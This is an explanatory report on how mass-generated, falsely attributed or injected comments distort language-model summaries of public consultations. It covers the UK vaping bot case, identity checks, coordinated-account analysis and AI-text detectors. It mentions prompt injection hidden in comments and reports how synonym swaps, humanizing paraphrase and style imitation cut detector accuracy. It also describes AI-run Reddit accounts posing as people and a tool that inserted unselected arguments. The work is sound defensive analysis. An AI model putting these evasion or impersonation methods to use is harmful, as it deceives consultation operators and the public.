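# Adversarial and AI-generated inputs in language-model summaries of online discussion

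## How public comments become a machine-written summary, and what can distort it

A language-model summary of online discussion is a short, machine-written account of what many people have written about a question. A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and can use them to generate new text. Governments use these summaries for public consultations, platforms for debates among their users, and researchers for surveys and forum posts. The summaries are appealing mainly because there are so many comments to read. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, an in-house UK government team that builds AI tools, reports that the government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses.

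*Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes what tends to happen when contributions pile up: participants stop reading one another and repeat ideas already posted, and the authority that asked for comments struggles to evaluate them. A summary reduces that work, but it also replaces the comments for whoever reads it. A minister who reads four pages instead of 100,000 responses relies on those pages to learn how many people object and why. Anyone who can easily generate comments, word them so that a model gives them more weight, or plant an instruction in one may be able to change the summary without persuading anyone.

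### The stages of a summary pipeline

A summary pipeline collects, cleans, groups and counts comments, then has a language model write a summary. Some systems skip some of these steps.

Collection gathers web forms, PDF attachments, interview transcripts or platform posts into one dataset, often a spreadsheet with one row per submission. Later steps treat each row as one person's comment, whether or not it came from a real person.

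Systems differ in how much they change comments during cleaning. The operators of Consult, the UK government's tool, put responses into the right format and leave the free text alone, according to *Consult*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in May 2025. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) describes a much more extensive three-step procedure, which turns messy, many-topic contributions to a French national debate into standardised single opinions. This improves the later grouping, but it also means that a model has reworked the citizen's text before the counting starts.

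The next step converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a computer can compare with others. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that are close together, even when they share few words, as with "The fee is too high" and "I can't afford this charge". A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. A clustering algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters, which are groups of comments (or of participants) classed as similar. Many such algorithms look for regions where embeddings are densely packed, so a thousand paraphrases of one text can produce a cluster.

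Several current systems skip embeddings and have a language model group the comments. DSIT tried BERTopic, an established topic-modelling program, but dropped it because users found its topics hard to understand, could not easily use their own framework, and had trouble assigning one response to several topics. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) also reports that a method using only language models performed better than methods combining them with older techniques, such as the topic modelling that health officials used for the 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping. When a language model does the grouping, text that sways language models can affect the groups as well as the final summary.

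Summary tools differ in what they count. Consult counts responses that mention a theme. Sensemaker, a toolkit from Google's incubator Jigsaw, reports the percentage of statements on each topic, and these percentages add up to more than 100 because one statement can fall under several topics. Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the AI Objectives Institute, counts the respondents who discuss each topic. One person can skew these counts by writing many statements or inventing many respondents.

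A person or a model then chooses quotations. The system in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) had a model pick three to five quotations for each of 190 themes, and people reviewed the result. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) required a verbatim quotation for every topic that their model extracted from 4,322 submissions on the EU's Digital Fairness Act, which produced 20,951 quotations for 15,368 topic labels. This requirement is a good safeguard against a model inventing an opinion, but a verbatim quotation proves only that somebody submitted the words.

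In the last step, the model writes the summary. It often summarises each subtopic and then summarises those summaries, so a misjudgement in a subtopic summary can carry through to the overview, where readers no longer have the comments in front of them.

### What three systems leave to people

Consult runs as a chain of prompts. The model expands the consultation question with background, labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, and extracts topics from batches of responses. It then merges similar topics and rewords them neutrally. The policy team reviews the list and can add, edit or remove topics before the model assigns each response to those that fit, with a reason. The output is a dashboard, and civil servants write the report. In July the government put interested teams on a waiting list ahead of a full cross-government rollout in 2027, according to its sign-up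 notice, *Consult* (2026).

The fullest test of Consult used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on health and disability benefits, for which 125 people checked 87,738 responses. The Incubator for AI measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines the share of the correct themes that the tool found with the share of its themes that were correct; 1 is perfect. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. But the reviewers started from the themes Consult had assigned and amended them, at a median of 19 seconds a response, which favours agreement with the tool. The Department for Transport's own system scored 0.93 when people corrected the themes it had assigned and 0.75 when they had assigned themes independently, though the two tests covered different questions.

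The F1 score measures how accurately Consult labels the content of comments, so even a perfect score would not show whether any were fabricated. If a fabricated comment is about cost, a human reviewer and Consult would both be right to label it "cost".

The Incubator separately evaluated responses from a campaign on a third-party website. The agreement score between two reviewers was only about 0.48, and Consult's scores with them were 0.46 and 0.42. A follow-up with one reviewer gave 0.86. Such a large jump suggests that the score depends heavily on how the review is set up.

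Sensemaker takes statements as input, along with votes where a platform supplies them. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, a model identifies topics and subtopics, sorts the statements into them and describes the themes it finds in the text. The overview condenses the themes of all the subtopics, and a separate short section covers the five subtopics with the most statements. To find common ground and disagreement, however, the software selects statements by their votes rather than their wording, and leaves out any with fewer than 20 votes. Citations let readers check the statements behind those passages. On repeated runs, comments are sorted into the same topics about 90% of the time, so a small difference between two summaries may be noise.

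The best-known deployment was in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents submitted ideas and voted more than a million times through Polis, a platform where participants vote on one another's statements. People defined the goals, recruited participants, chose the platform and decided what to do with the findings. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* tells organisers to work with their platform partner to keep bad actors out.

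Talk to the City extracts claims from responses, groups them into topics and subtopics, attaches quotations and identifies possible disagreements between groups of respondents. Whoever commissions the report can edit the prompts, including the number of clusters and how aggressively the tool merges duplicates. In a case study of interviews with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan, reviewers corrected or removed 4.91% of 529 extracted claims. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* excludes identity-validated voting from the tool's intended uses and assumes that whoever creates a report can survey a sufficiently representative sample.

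All three therefore rely on someone earlier in the process to establish who the commenters are. DSIT's list of Consult's risks includes model bias, opaque reasoning, specialist vocabulary and unresolved legal questions, but not fabricated responses.

### Four kinds of input

A comment is contaminated if it misstates who is speaking or how many people are, or if someone designed it to influence the model more than its content alone would.

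The clearest case of distortion is one person posing as many commenters. An operator with a language model can produce a thousand comments that differ in wording, tone and invented circumstances, and submit them under a thousand names. Each comment may be reasonable by itself, but together they give the false impression that a thousand people wrote them.

A real person who submits a sincere view only once can still distort a summary by wording the comment so that a model gives it more space than its content would earn from a careful human reader.

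A comment can also contain a prompt injection, which is text that the model treats as an instruction instead of as material to summarize. A single successful injection could affect how the model handles everything else in the same batch, so an attacker may not need to post many comments to do damage.

*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for automated fact-checking, where attackers generate comments and personas, craft documents to rank higher in a search, or inject prompts into the model that gives the verdict. Fact-checking is a different task, so the parallel is limited, but one result the paper cites also applies here. Attackers can mislead detection systems without generating any text, by inserting selected comments from real users, so a contaminated comment can be written entirely by a human.

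An AI-assisted comment expresses the view of a real person who wrote it with a model's help. If somebody drafts a comment in Polish and submits a model's English translation, the summary should count her as one person with one view. Behrendt and colleagues treat translation as an aid to equal participation because it includes people whom language would otherwise shut out. They also describe an experiment in which a model suggested rephrasings during one-to-one conversations about gun control; the conversations improved and participants felt better understood. An operator who deletes everything that looks machine-written removes these people's comments along with the fake ones. A resident who signs a campaign's template letter is also expressing a real opinion in borrowed words, but if she sends it under forty names, she makes one person look like forty.

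AI assistance may still narrow the range of arguments in a consultation. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and by models across 195 New York Times debates. In the human essays, 65.3% of the main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% in essays by models without special prompting. *DOCKET* (2026), which draws on 42.3 million comments on US federal rules, asked models how a proposed rule should change. The answers mostly contained claims that government and industry commenters had made, and rarely those of unions, advocates or individuals, even when the prompt assigned the model a persona. In both studies the models wrote alone, whereas people who edit an AI draft can restore their own reasons. The findings justify monitoring the range of arguments as AI assistance spreads, but not discounting any particular commenter.

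### What counts as distortion

A summary can misstate how many people hold a view, which reasons they give, or which views exist. For example, a consultation might receive 1,000 genuine comments on a proposal, 600 for and 400 against, before somebody adds 1,000 generated comments, all against.

If 400 of 1,000 genuine comments oppose a proposal and someone adds 1,000 generated comments opposing it, the pipeline reports 70% opposition instead of 40%. With N generated comments, the reported share is (400 + N) / (1,000 + N), so 200 are enough for a tie, 201 for a majority, and 500 for 60% opposition.

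Generated comments also change which reasons for opposition appear most common. Suppose that 80 of the 400 genuine opponents object to the cost, as do all 1,000 generated comments. The share of opposing comments that mention cost rises from 20% to 77% (1,080 of 1,400), and the other 320 people's reasons become a minor theme.

Added comments can also push a genuine view out of the summary. If 60 genuine commenters worry about wheelchair access, they make up 6% of 1,000 comments but only 3% of 2,000. A report that covers only themes above 5% would omit their concern in the second case. The Incubator for AI used that cut-off when it compared theme rankings.

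Summaries can under-represent minority views even when nobody has planted fake comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries systematically under-represented minority positions, and the order of the opinions in the input also affected the result. A specially trained judge model scored how well each summary captured individual opinions, but its ratings correlate with people's at only about 0.48, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. An auditor who finds a minority view missing therefore cannot assume that fake comments pushed it out, but can compare the summaries produced with and without the suspect comments.

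All of this assumes that the operator has said whose views the summary should report. In the invented consultation, those are the views of the genuine commenters, and 40% is the right answer for them. It may be badly wrong for the town they live in, because people who choose to comment are not a random sample. The Department for Transport warns that the prevalence of a theme cannot be taken as the share of the wider public that holds it. If opponents were twice as likely as supporters to write in, 40% opposition among commenters would correspond to 25% among residents. Checking for fakes would not reveal this difference, since every comment could be genuine.

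*How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) therefore aims to present results as reflecting a specific community or corpus, not the general public. The transport department's internal guidance recommends "a dominant view was" over "47% of respondents felt". This looser wording is sensible when the likely error is a few misread responses. But in the invented consultation, fake responses have turned a 40% minority into the dominant view, so a report using the looser wording would still name the wrong side.

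## Checking who sent the comments

A comment sent through a web form leaves a record of when it arrived, the network address it came from, the route the sender took through the form and often a name or email address. An operator can search these records for one sender posing as many, without judging whether the text sounds human. Even if each of the 1,000 generated comments in the invented consultation reads like the work of a different resident, finding that they all arrived overnight from three network addresses would suggest that they share a source.

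### The UK vaping consultation of 2023

Between 12 October and 6 December 2023, the UK's Department of Health and Social Care asked the public about phasing out tobacco sales and restricting vapes, including disposable ones. Officials received 118,756 responses, according to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). They removed 90,835 that they attributed to bots (programs that submit forms automatically) and analysed the remaining 27,921, which came from 896 organisations and 27,025 individuals.

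The officials removed responses whose data did not fit the route a person would have taken when filling in the form by hand. Many of these were duplicates, and they arrived in rapid succession from a few IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

In October 2026, Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published a short report on the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control*, drawing partly on a freedom of information request. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) describes their findings in detail. None of the removed responses contained written text. All but two answered only three questions, and more than 99.9% of that group opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. In the same number of responses, 90,833, the respondent claimed to have heard about the consultation through social media.

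Maani and Gilmore calculate that if the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Among the responses it kept, 79.6% supported them. To get 81.3%, Maani and Gilmore seem to have counted every genuine respondent who did not support the restrictions as an opponent (90,833 plus 20.4% of 27,921, out of 118,756). Some of those people probably ticked "don't know", as about 5% did on other questions, so the true figure may be about a point lower, but the bots would still have reversed the result.

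The Guardian and IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* both called the senders AI bots. The IBTimes UK article also reported heavily duplicated wording, but responses made only of ticked boxes have no wording to duplicate. *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), a press release from Gilmore's university, the University of Bath, refers only to bots and automation, and the paper does not identify the technology that produced the responses. A few lines of ordinary code can tick three boxes 90,000 times, and the published evidence gives no reason to think that anybody used a language model.

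The missing text also limits what the case shows about machine-written summaries. The form had 27 free-text boxes, and the department used topic modelling to group what individuals wrote in them. The bots left those boxes empty, so they could have reversed the percentages without changing any theme or quotation. A report that counted the bots would have shown a large majority opposing the restrictions alongside written comments mostly from supporters. An auditor can look for that kind of mismatch between the tick-box answers and the text.

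In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used GPT-2, an early language model, to write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health cover for people on low incomes. He described the experiment in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019). His bot submitted 1,001 of the 1,810 comments that the federal website received (55%), and he later withdrew the bot's comments. When he asked people to tell generated comments from human ones, they did no better than chance. Weiss tested only whether people could identify the comments by reading them, so an official who had looked at the submission records might have done better.

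Nobody outside DHSC has been able to check its classification. The department refused the researchers' first request, citing cost. It then withheld metadata and demographic data under the exemptions for national security and law enforcement, and finally supplied a summary table and a file containing only the answers. The pattern in those answers makes it hard to believe that many real people were among the 90,835, but the department has published neither its exact method nor an error rate.

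The researchers also don't know who sent the responses. They think the volume and uniform direction suggest a coordinated campaign, and they point to earlier efforts by the tobacco industry to flood consultations. But according to Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026), they could not establish who organised this one or exactly what it was for. Their comparison with the UK's consultation on plain cigarette packaging needs care because, although campaigns accounted for 665,989 of its 668,433 responses, a campaign response can come from a real person who signed a form letter.

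A DHSC spokesperson said that the controls had worked. Maani worries that future campaigns will be harder to catch, and that nobody will know about the ones officials miss. Both can be right, because the department caught a campaign that made no visible effort to look like 90,000 people, which is little evidence of how it would fare against one that did.

### What the submission records catch

The most convincing of these signs is an impossible path through the form. Many forms show question 12 only to people who answered yes to question 11, or block progress until the respondent has answered a compulsory question. A program that sends data straight to the server may skip these steps and leave a record that the form could not have produced. The check rarely flags genuine respondents, because somebody using the form normally cannot create such a record. It may flag them wrongly if staff changed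 the form while it was in use or typed in answers that arrived on paper. The check does not deter anyone from taking part, but it misses a program that opens an ordinary browser and clicks through every page.

Timing is less decisive. A bot may finish a long form in a few seconds, or submit a response every two seconds through the night. But a trade association member who pastes in prepared text also finishes quickly, and genuine responses bunch together after a television report or just before a deadline. Rejecting every fast response would therefore exclude people who use prepared text along with the bots. A patient attacker can also avoid suspicious timing by spreading comments out. Over the eight weeks of the vaping consultation, 1,000 comments would come to about 18 a day.

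Operators can use network addresses to catch an attacker who uses few connections. If the 1,000 generated comments in the invented consultation come equally from five addresses, each address sends 200, far more than an ordinary household would. A public library, university or care home might send that many, as might a mobile network that puts many customers behind one address. If an operator accepts three comments per address and 40 people respond from the same library, the limit blocks 37 of them, who are likely to be people without a connection at home. An attacker who rents access to a thousand household connections can submit one comment from each and never reach the limit.

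A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, also makes an attack harder, but it stops some people with poor eyesight or little computer experience from commenting. Maani and Gilmore mention CAPTCHAs and limits per address as ways to make automation harder, but note that the incentive to influence a consultation remains.

Each sign has innocent explanations, so it makes sense to combine them. *Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses* describes an international web survey of people with Long COVID that fraudulent responses substantially disrupted. The researchers checked completion times, start and end times, locations, duplicates and suspicious patterns in email addresses. They kept 17% of the responses in the first round and 49% in the second, a week later. Many of the rejected responses were incomplete, so these figures don't show how many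 were fraudulent.

In the same survey, the measures against fraud may also have excluded real patients. The researchers closed the survey link as soon as they noticed the problem, restricted how they recruited participants and added questions to test whether answers were valid. Each step probably kept some fraudsters out, but sharing the link in fewer places also means that fewer patients come across it. People with Long COVID often have fatigue or trouble concentrating, so some may leave a longer questionnaire unfinished, and the researchers also removed incomplete responses.

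Some operators ask respondents about their interests. The vaping consultation had a compulsory question about links to the tobacco industry, and 307 respondents declared one. The government summarised their views but disregarded them when it set policy, because a World Health Organization treaty obliges it to protect health policy from the tobacco industry. It did not ask about links to the vaping industry, although vape retailers were among the respondents. Honest people can answer such a question in a few seconds, and their answers show readers who is speaking. People can still lie, but a false declaration may help an investigator later.

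### Asking the people named as senders

When comments arrive with names and contact details, the operator can ask the named people whether they sent them. This can catch fraud that server records may miss, because a campaign can submit comments under strangers' names at a plausible speed and through ordinary connections.

Writing to the named senders to check whether they sent the comments works only if the names belong to real people. *Fake Comments* (2021), a report by New York's Attorney General, describes two large operations during the US government's 2017 consultation on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The broadband industry funded one, which produced more than 8.5 million comments, many in the names of real people who had not agreed to send them. In the other, a 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million comments under invented names. The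 people impersonated in the first operation could deny sending the comments if contacted, but letters to the student's invented senders would have gone unanswered.

An operator who looks only at the replies can miss fraud, because fictitious senders cannot reply. Suppose that all 1,000 generated comments in the invented consultation carry made-up names, and the operator writes to 200 of the 2,000 senders at random. On average, the sample contains 60 genuine supporters, 40 genuine opponents and 100 people who do not exist. If 40% of the real people reply, the operator receives 40 answers, all confirming the comments. However, 24 of the 60 supporters answered (40%), compared with only 16 of the 140 apparent opponents (11%), which suggests fraud. An operator should therefore compare reply rates between the two sides and count undeliverable messages, as well as reading the answers.

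A fairly small sample can detect forged names, but estimating how many there are takes a larger one. If 5% of the names in a batch are forged and 60 randomly chosen people give a clear answer, the chance that at least one of them disowns the comment is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. But if 3 people out of 50 disown their comments, the true share could reasonably be anything from about 1% to 17%, or roughly 130 to 1,700 forged comments in a batch of 10,000. People may also forget what they sent. Somebody who clicked a button on a campaign's website three months ago may honestly deny having written to a regulator. Showing people the comment and its date should help.

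In 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, considered rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. While considering them, it received more than 20,000 emails through CiviClick, an online advocacy platform. Some of the people named as senders disowned the emails. The district's board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

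A denial is evidence that somebody used a name without permission, but it does not show whether that was a platform, its client or an outsider filling in the client's web form. A few denials also cannot show how many of the 20,000 emails were false. It is even harder to tell from them what role AI played, because ordinary mail-merge software can put 20,000 names on a handful of templates. The narrow vote does not show that the emails changed any board member's mind.

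The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, had separated these questions in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). Under its definitions, a mass comment may come from a real person who joined a campaign, a computer-generated comment has its substance written by software, and a falsely attributed comment carries the name of someone who did not submit it, though one comment can be all three. The conference suggested that agencies consider tools for checking that a commenter is human. It also recommended letting people report comments that others had sent in their names and ask the agency to remove or anonymise them.

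That last recommendation puts the burden on the victims, who must first find the comment. Still, it suits US rulemaking reasonably well, because agencies are supposed to weigh evidence and arguments, and a false name doesn't make a sound statistic wrong. The recommendation offers less protection to a summary that reports how many people hold a view.

### The EU tobacco-tax dispute

The European Commission suspects coordinated interference in its consultation on a proposal to raise the minimum duty on 1,000 cigarettes from €90 to €215. Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback* reports that thousands of largely anonymous responses arrived in the consultation's final hours, all promoting the industry's arguments. Other responses appeared to be forged in the names of public health experts. The Commission did not say who was responsible.

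Génération Sans Tabac, an anti-smoking organisation, cites findings of fraudulent contributions by a group called Impact Unfiltered and describes them as part of a wider pattern of bots inflating opposition to regulation. The writer Rutger Bregman called the supposed citizens "corporate sock puppets" on LinkedIn.

A sceptical writer in The Critic finds nothing suspicious in the turnout. The consultation attracted 18,480 responses to a tax that would affect tens of millions of people, and the writer would expect a professional bot operation to produce many more. The writer argues that people respond when a proposal affects their daily lives. An EU consultation on daylight saving time drew 4.6 million responses in 2018, which can be explained without a conspiracy.

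The sceptics are right that a large or one-sided response does not prove manipulation by itself. A rush before the deadline is also weak evidence, since genuine campaigns send their last reminders then. But the modest total does not rule out manipulation, because an attacker needs only enough comments to change the result. In the invented consultation, 201 would produce a false majority. The comments in experts' names are the easiest to check, because the Commission can ask the experts. If they deny writing them, that would establish forgery in those cases, but it would not show whether the thousands of anonymous responses came from smokers, vapers or a program.

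Critics of the tobacco industry have made a different complaint, apparently about a separate EU consultation. According to Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, an AI tool offered people eleven "important aspects" to choose from, only one of which supported stricter rules. In at least 50 cases, researchers found, the tool added arguments against regulation that the user had not selected. If that account is accurate, real people sent the comments, and an identity check would have found nothing wrong. Senders who agreed with the final text had used AI to help write their comments, but those who did not notice the added arguments may have put their names to views they do not hold.

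### What verified identity costs

Operators who want to prevent impersonation can ask for proof before they accept a comment. An emailed confirmation link stops people from using addresses they cannot open, though anybody can easily create new addresses. Sending a code to a mobile phone means that each extra identity needs another phone number. An official digital identity, or a check against a list of residents, can come close to limiting each person to one identity.

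An Irish consultation collected no identifying data, so its organisers could not identify fraud. Without such data, nobody can leak respondents' names, and employees can criticise their employer's industry without leaving a record of their identity. But organisers cannot easily collect the data after the consultation closes, so an auditor would have no records to examine. As a compromise, an operator could store addresses and times separately from the comments, limit who may see this data, and delete it after the audit.

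Strong checks also keep genuine people away, and they affect some groups more than others. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian that every barrier against bots makes it harder for real people to take part. People without current documents or a smartphone face the most trouble. Others, such as migrants with an uncertain legal status or staff in a regulated firm, have the documents but will not show them to the authority they are criticising.

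Identity checks can distort the result even without an attack if they discourage one side more than the other. Suppose that the checks exclude all 1,000 generated comments in the invented consultation, but also discourage 10% of the genuine supporters and 30% of the genuine opponents. The operator would then have 540 comments for the proposal and 280 against, and would report 34% opposition instead of the true 40%. That is much closer than the 70% it would have reported with the generated comments included. If nobody had attacked the consultation, though, the checks would have created a six-point error for no benefit.

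The strength of the check should therefore depend on what the summary will be used for. A council collecting ideas for a park loses little if somebody posts twice, since two copies of an idea are no more useful than one. The case for verification is stronger if a minister is going to quote the percentage in favour. The operator can have an independent body confirm that each respondent is a real and distinct person without passing on their name. This addresses the fear of retaliation but does not help people who lack documents. No version of the check prevents someone from paying verified people to submit a prepared opinion.

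### Finding accounts that act together

Social platforms give an auditor more evidence than consultations do. Most people respond to a consultation only once, whereas an account on a platform may have months of posts, links, reposts and replies. Patterns in that history can reveal coordinated accounts, which act together while appearing independent, even when each post looks normal.

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues set out a general method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2021). The analyst chooses a type of action, such as sharing links, and represents each account by the links it shared. The analyst then compares every pair of accounts. If two accounts each shared ten links and eight of the links were the same, their cosine similarity is 8 / √(10 × 10), or 0.8. With only two links in common, it would be 0.2. Finally, the analyst connects the pairs that score above a threshold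 and inspects the groups that form.

Popular items should count for less in this comparison. If 900 of 2,000 accounts shared the same newspaper article, two accounts having both shared it is weak evidence of coordination. Two accounts sharing a link that only four accounts shared is much stronger evidence. A common remedy is to multiply each item by the natural logarithm of the ratio of all accounts to those that shared it, which gives the article a weight of about 0.8 and the rare link a weight of about 6.2. Pacheco and colleagues applied their method to several kinds of behaviour, including shared images, sequences of hashtags and the timing of posts.

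The results depend heavily on the similarity threshold. Among 2,000 accounts there are 1,999,000 pairs, so an analyst who keeps the most similar 0.5% will draw about 10,000 connections whether or not anybody is coordinating. Groups can also grow by chance when one account resembles two others that have little in common with each other. Because the method only finds accounts that behave alike, a final inspection is needed to work out whether they are hiding a common operator. Members of a trade union, for example, may post the same link within an hour because the union asked them to, and they are not deceiving anyone if they say that they are members.

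The same reasoning can help with a consultation if the operator has kept enough records. An analyst could represent each response by its address, arrival time, browser, skipped questions and answer to "How did you hear about us?". The bot responses to the vaping consultation would have formed a very dense group. But genuine respondents who give the same answers will also look alike, so the comparison is much less informative when the form has only a few questions.

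A language model that words every message differently weakens text comparisons, including the near-duplicate matching that many operators rely on. It does not automatically change when the accounts post, which links they promote or whom they amplify. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2025) simulated accounts run by language models that tried to promote a cause among ordinary simulated users. When the agents were told who their teammates were, they amplified one another more closely, even without an explicit joint plan, and became almost as coordinated as agents that discussed and voted on a strategy.

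The simulation suggests that coordination can remain visible even when accounts no longer copy each other's wording. But its agents were trying to spread a message and had no particular need to hide from an analyst. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026) that groups of AI agents could vary their content and behaviour enough to escape detectors designed for copied posts. This is a policy argument, and they did not test an existing detector. Accounts that never share links, never support one another and post at unrelated times are harder to connect, but they are also less able to spread a message. That trade-off is much weaker in a consultation, where each fake respondent has to submit only one comment and needs no help from the others.

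An account may reveal little to other users about who runs it, as a covert experiment on Reddit showed. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts used invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's users had not consented, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended. After strong criticism, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

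According to the researchers' draft, no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments, but some may have kept suspicions to themselves because the forum's rules forbid accusing other users of bad faith. Reddit said that its own systems had caught many of the accounts, which suggests that the platform's internal records showed things that readers could not see. A researcher who downloads the forum's public posts for a summary has no access to those records. How much the comments distort the summary depends on what the tool counts. The moderators' list named 13 accounts, so a tool that counts people would add 13 false participants, while one that counts statements could add more than 1,700 statements from those accounts.

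## Estimating how much of the text is machine-written

When an operator has no submission records, or the records look ordinary, the main evidence left is the text itself. A detector, which scores how likely a text is to be machine-written, can help the operator estimate how many comments in a dataset are machine-written. It is much less reliable as proof of whether a person or a machine wrote a particular comment.

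### How detectors work

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and usually picking one of the more likely ones. Its text therefore tends to be predictable to other models. For example, after "The council should listen to", most models would give "residents" a far higher probability than "otters". GLTR, an early detector that *AEyeDE* (2026) describes, uses a reference model to find the probability and rank of each word. If most words rank near the top, the text is more likely to be machine-written.

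People write predictable sentences too, especially in formal letters. Binoculars, a newer detector, therefore measures how improbable the text is under one model and compares that with how improbable a second model's predictions are under the first. Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in the text with alternatives a model could have produced in the same places. An operator can use either method without first collecting comments labelled as human-written or machine-written.

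Developers of trained classifiers collect texts labelled as human or machine-written and adjust a neural network until it separates the two. Emi and Spero (2024) of Pangram Labs, a company that sells such a classifier, describe looking for human texts that their classifier gets wrong and adding similar machine-written texts to the training data. This makes it harder for the classifier to rely on the subject of a text. The classifier may still fail on text unlike its training data. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found that version 3 of Pangram did not detect text from two old OpenAI models but detected text from newer ones.

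Watermarks work only if whoever runs the generator has applied them. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the generator favours words from one half. Anyone with the key can count the favoured words. Unwatermarked text of 100 words would contain about 50, give or take 5, so a count of 75 would be very strong evidence of a watermark. A 20-word comment with 15 favoured words has the same proportion but is weaker evidence, because unwatermarked text would reach that count about 2% of the time.

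An attacker can avoid watermark detection by using a model that doesn't add watermarks, and Dolezal and colleagues say text watermarks are easy to circumvent. An operator who finds no watermark therefore learns very little about whether a model wrote the text. Finding one shows that a model produced the words, but a real person may have asked it to.

An operator can run any of these methods on any comment, except for watermark detection, which needs a key. The operator also chooses a threshold, the score above which to flag a comment. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate (the share of machine-written texts flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of human-written texts flagged). Researchers often compare detectors by their true positive rates when the false positive rate is fixed at 1%.

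### What recent tests found

The best commercial detectors now make few mistakes on text that nobody has tried to disguise. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and one open-source classifier on human writing ranging from excerpts of novels to reviews. Four language models produced similar texts for comparison, according to Chicago Booth's account of the study. Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were almost zero on medium and long passages and generally below 1% on short ones, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*. GPTZero and Originality.ai kept their false positive rates at or below 1% on longer texts but performed poorly on very short ones. The open-source classifier wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text, according to *Artificial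 Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief from BFI, the University of Chicago institute that published the paper.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the same three commercial detectors on 495 human passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that the detectors missed at most 0.7% of plain machine-written text. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%). Zero errors in 495 passages is a very good result, but the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, which would mean 60 people wrongly flagged out of 10,000.

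Detection fell sharply when Epoch AI had the models imitate a particular author's style. Software that rewrites text to sound more human can have a similar effect. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that, on text from the DeepSeek model, GPTZero scored 82.3% after an ordinary automatic paraphrase but 52% after a "humanizing" one. Copyleaks's score fell less, from 81.2% to 71%.

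Imitation may still leave traces that human readers miss. Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, gave GPT-4 the comment histories of Reddit users and had it write replies in their place. The researchers could not easily tell the real and artificial comments apart by reading them, but the two sets had clearly different embeddings. This is encouraging for detection, but the researchers knew which comments were artificial, and all of those came from one model. An operator dealing with an unknown model would not have those labels.

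Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors that anyone can run without paying a vendor. They set each threshold so that it would flag 1% of unaltered human texts, then measured how many machine-written texts it caught before and after two kinds of rewording. Results for five of the nine were:

| Detector | Unaltered | Automatic paraphrase | Synonyms for about a fifth of the words |
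|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (with GPT-Neo) | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Lastde | 41% | 18% | 9% |
| RADAR | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 19% | 17% |

Paraphrasing did less damage to the best of these detectors than older research suggests, probably because the paraphrasing model leaves its own patterns in the text. Replacing words with synonyms did much more damage to the detectors that rely on how predictable the words are, because it swaps likely words for less likely ones. The two trained classifiers, RADAR and RoBERTa, were less affected, but they caught less than a quarter of the machine-written text even before it was altered.

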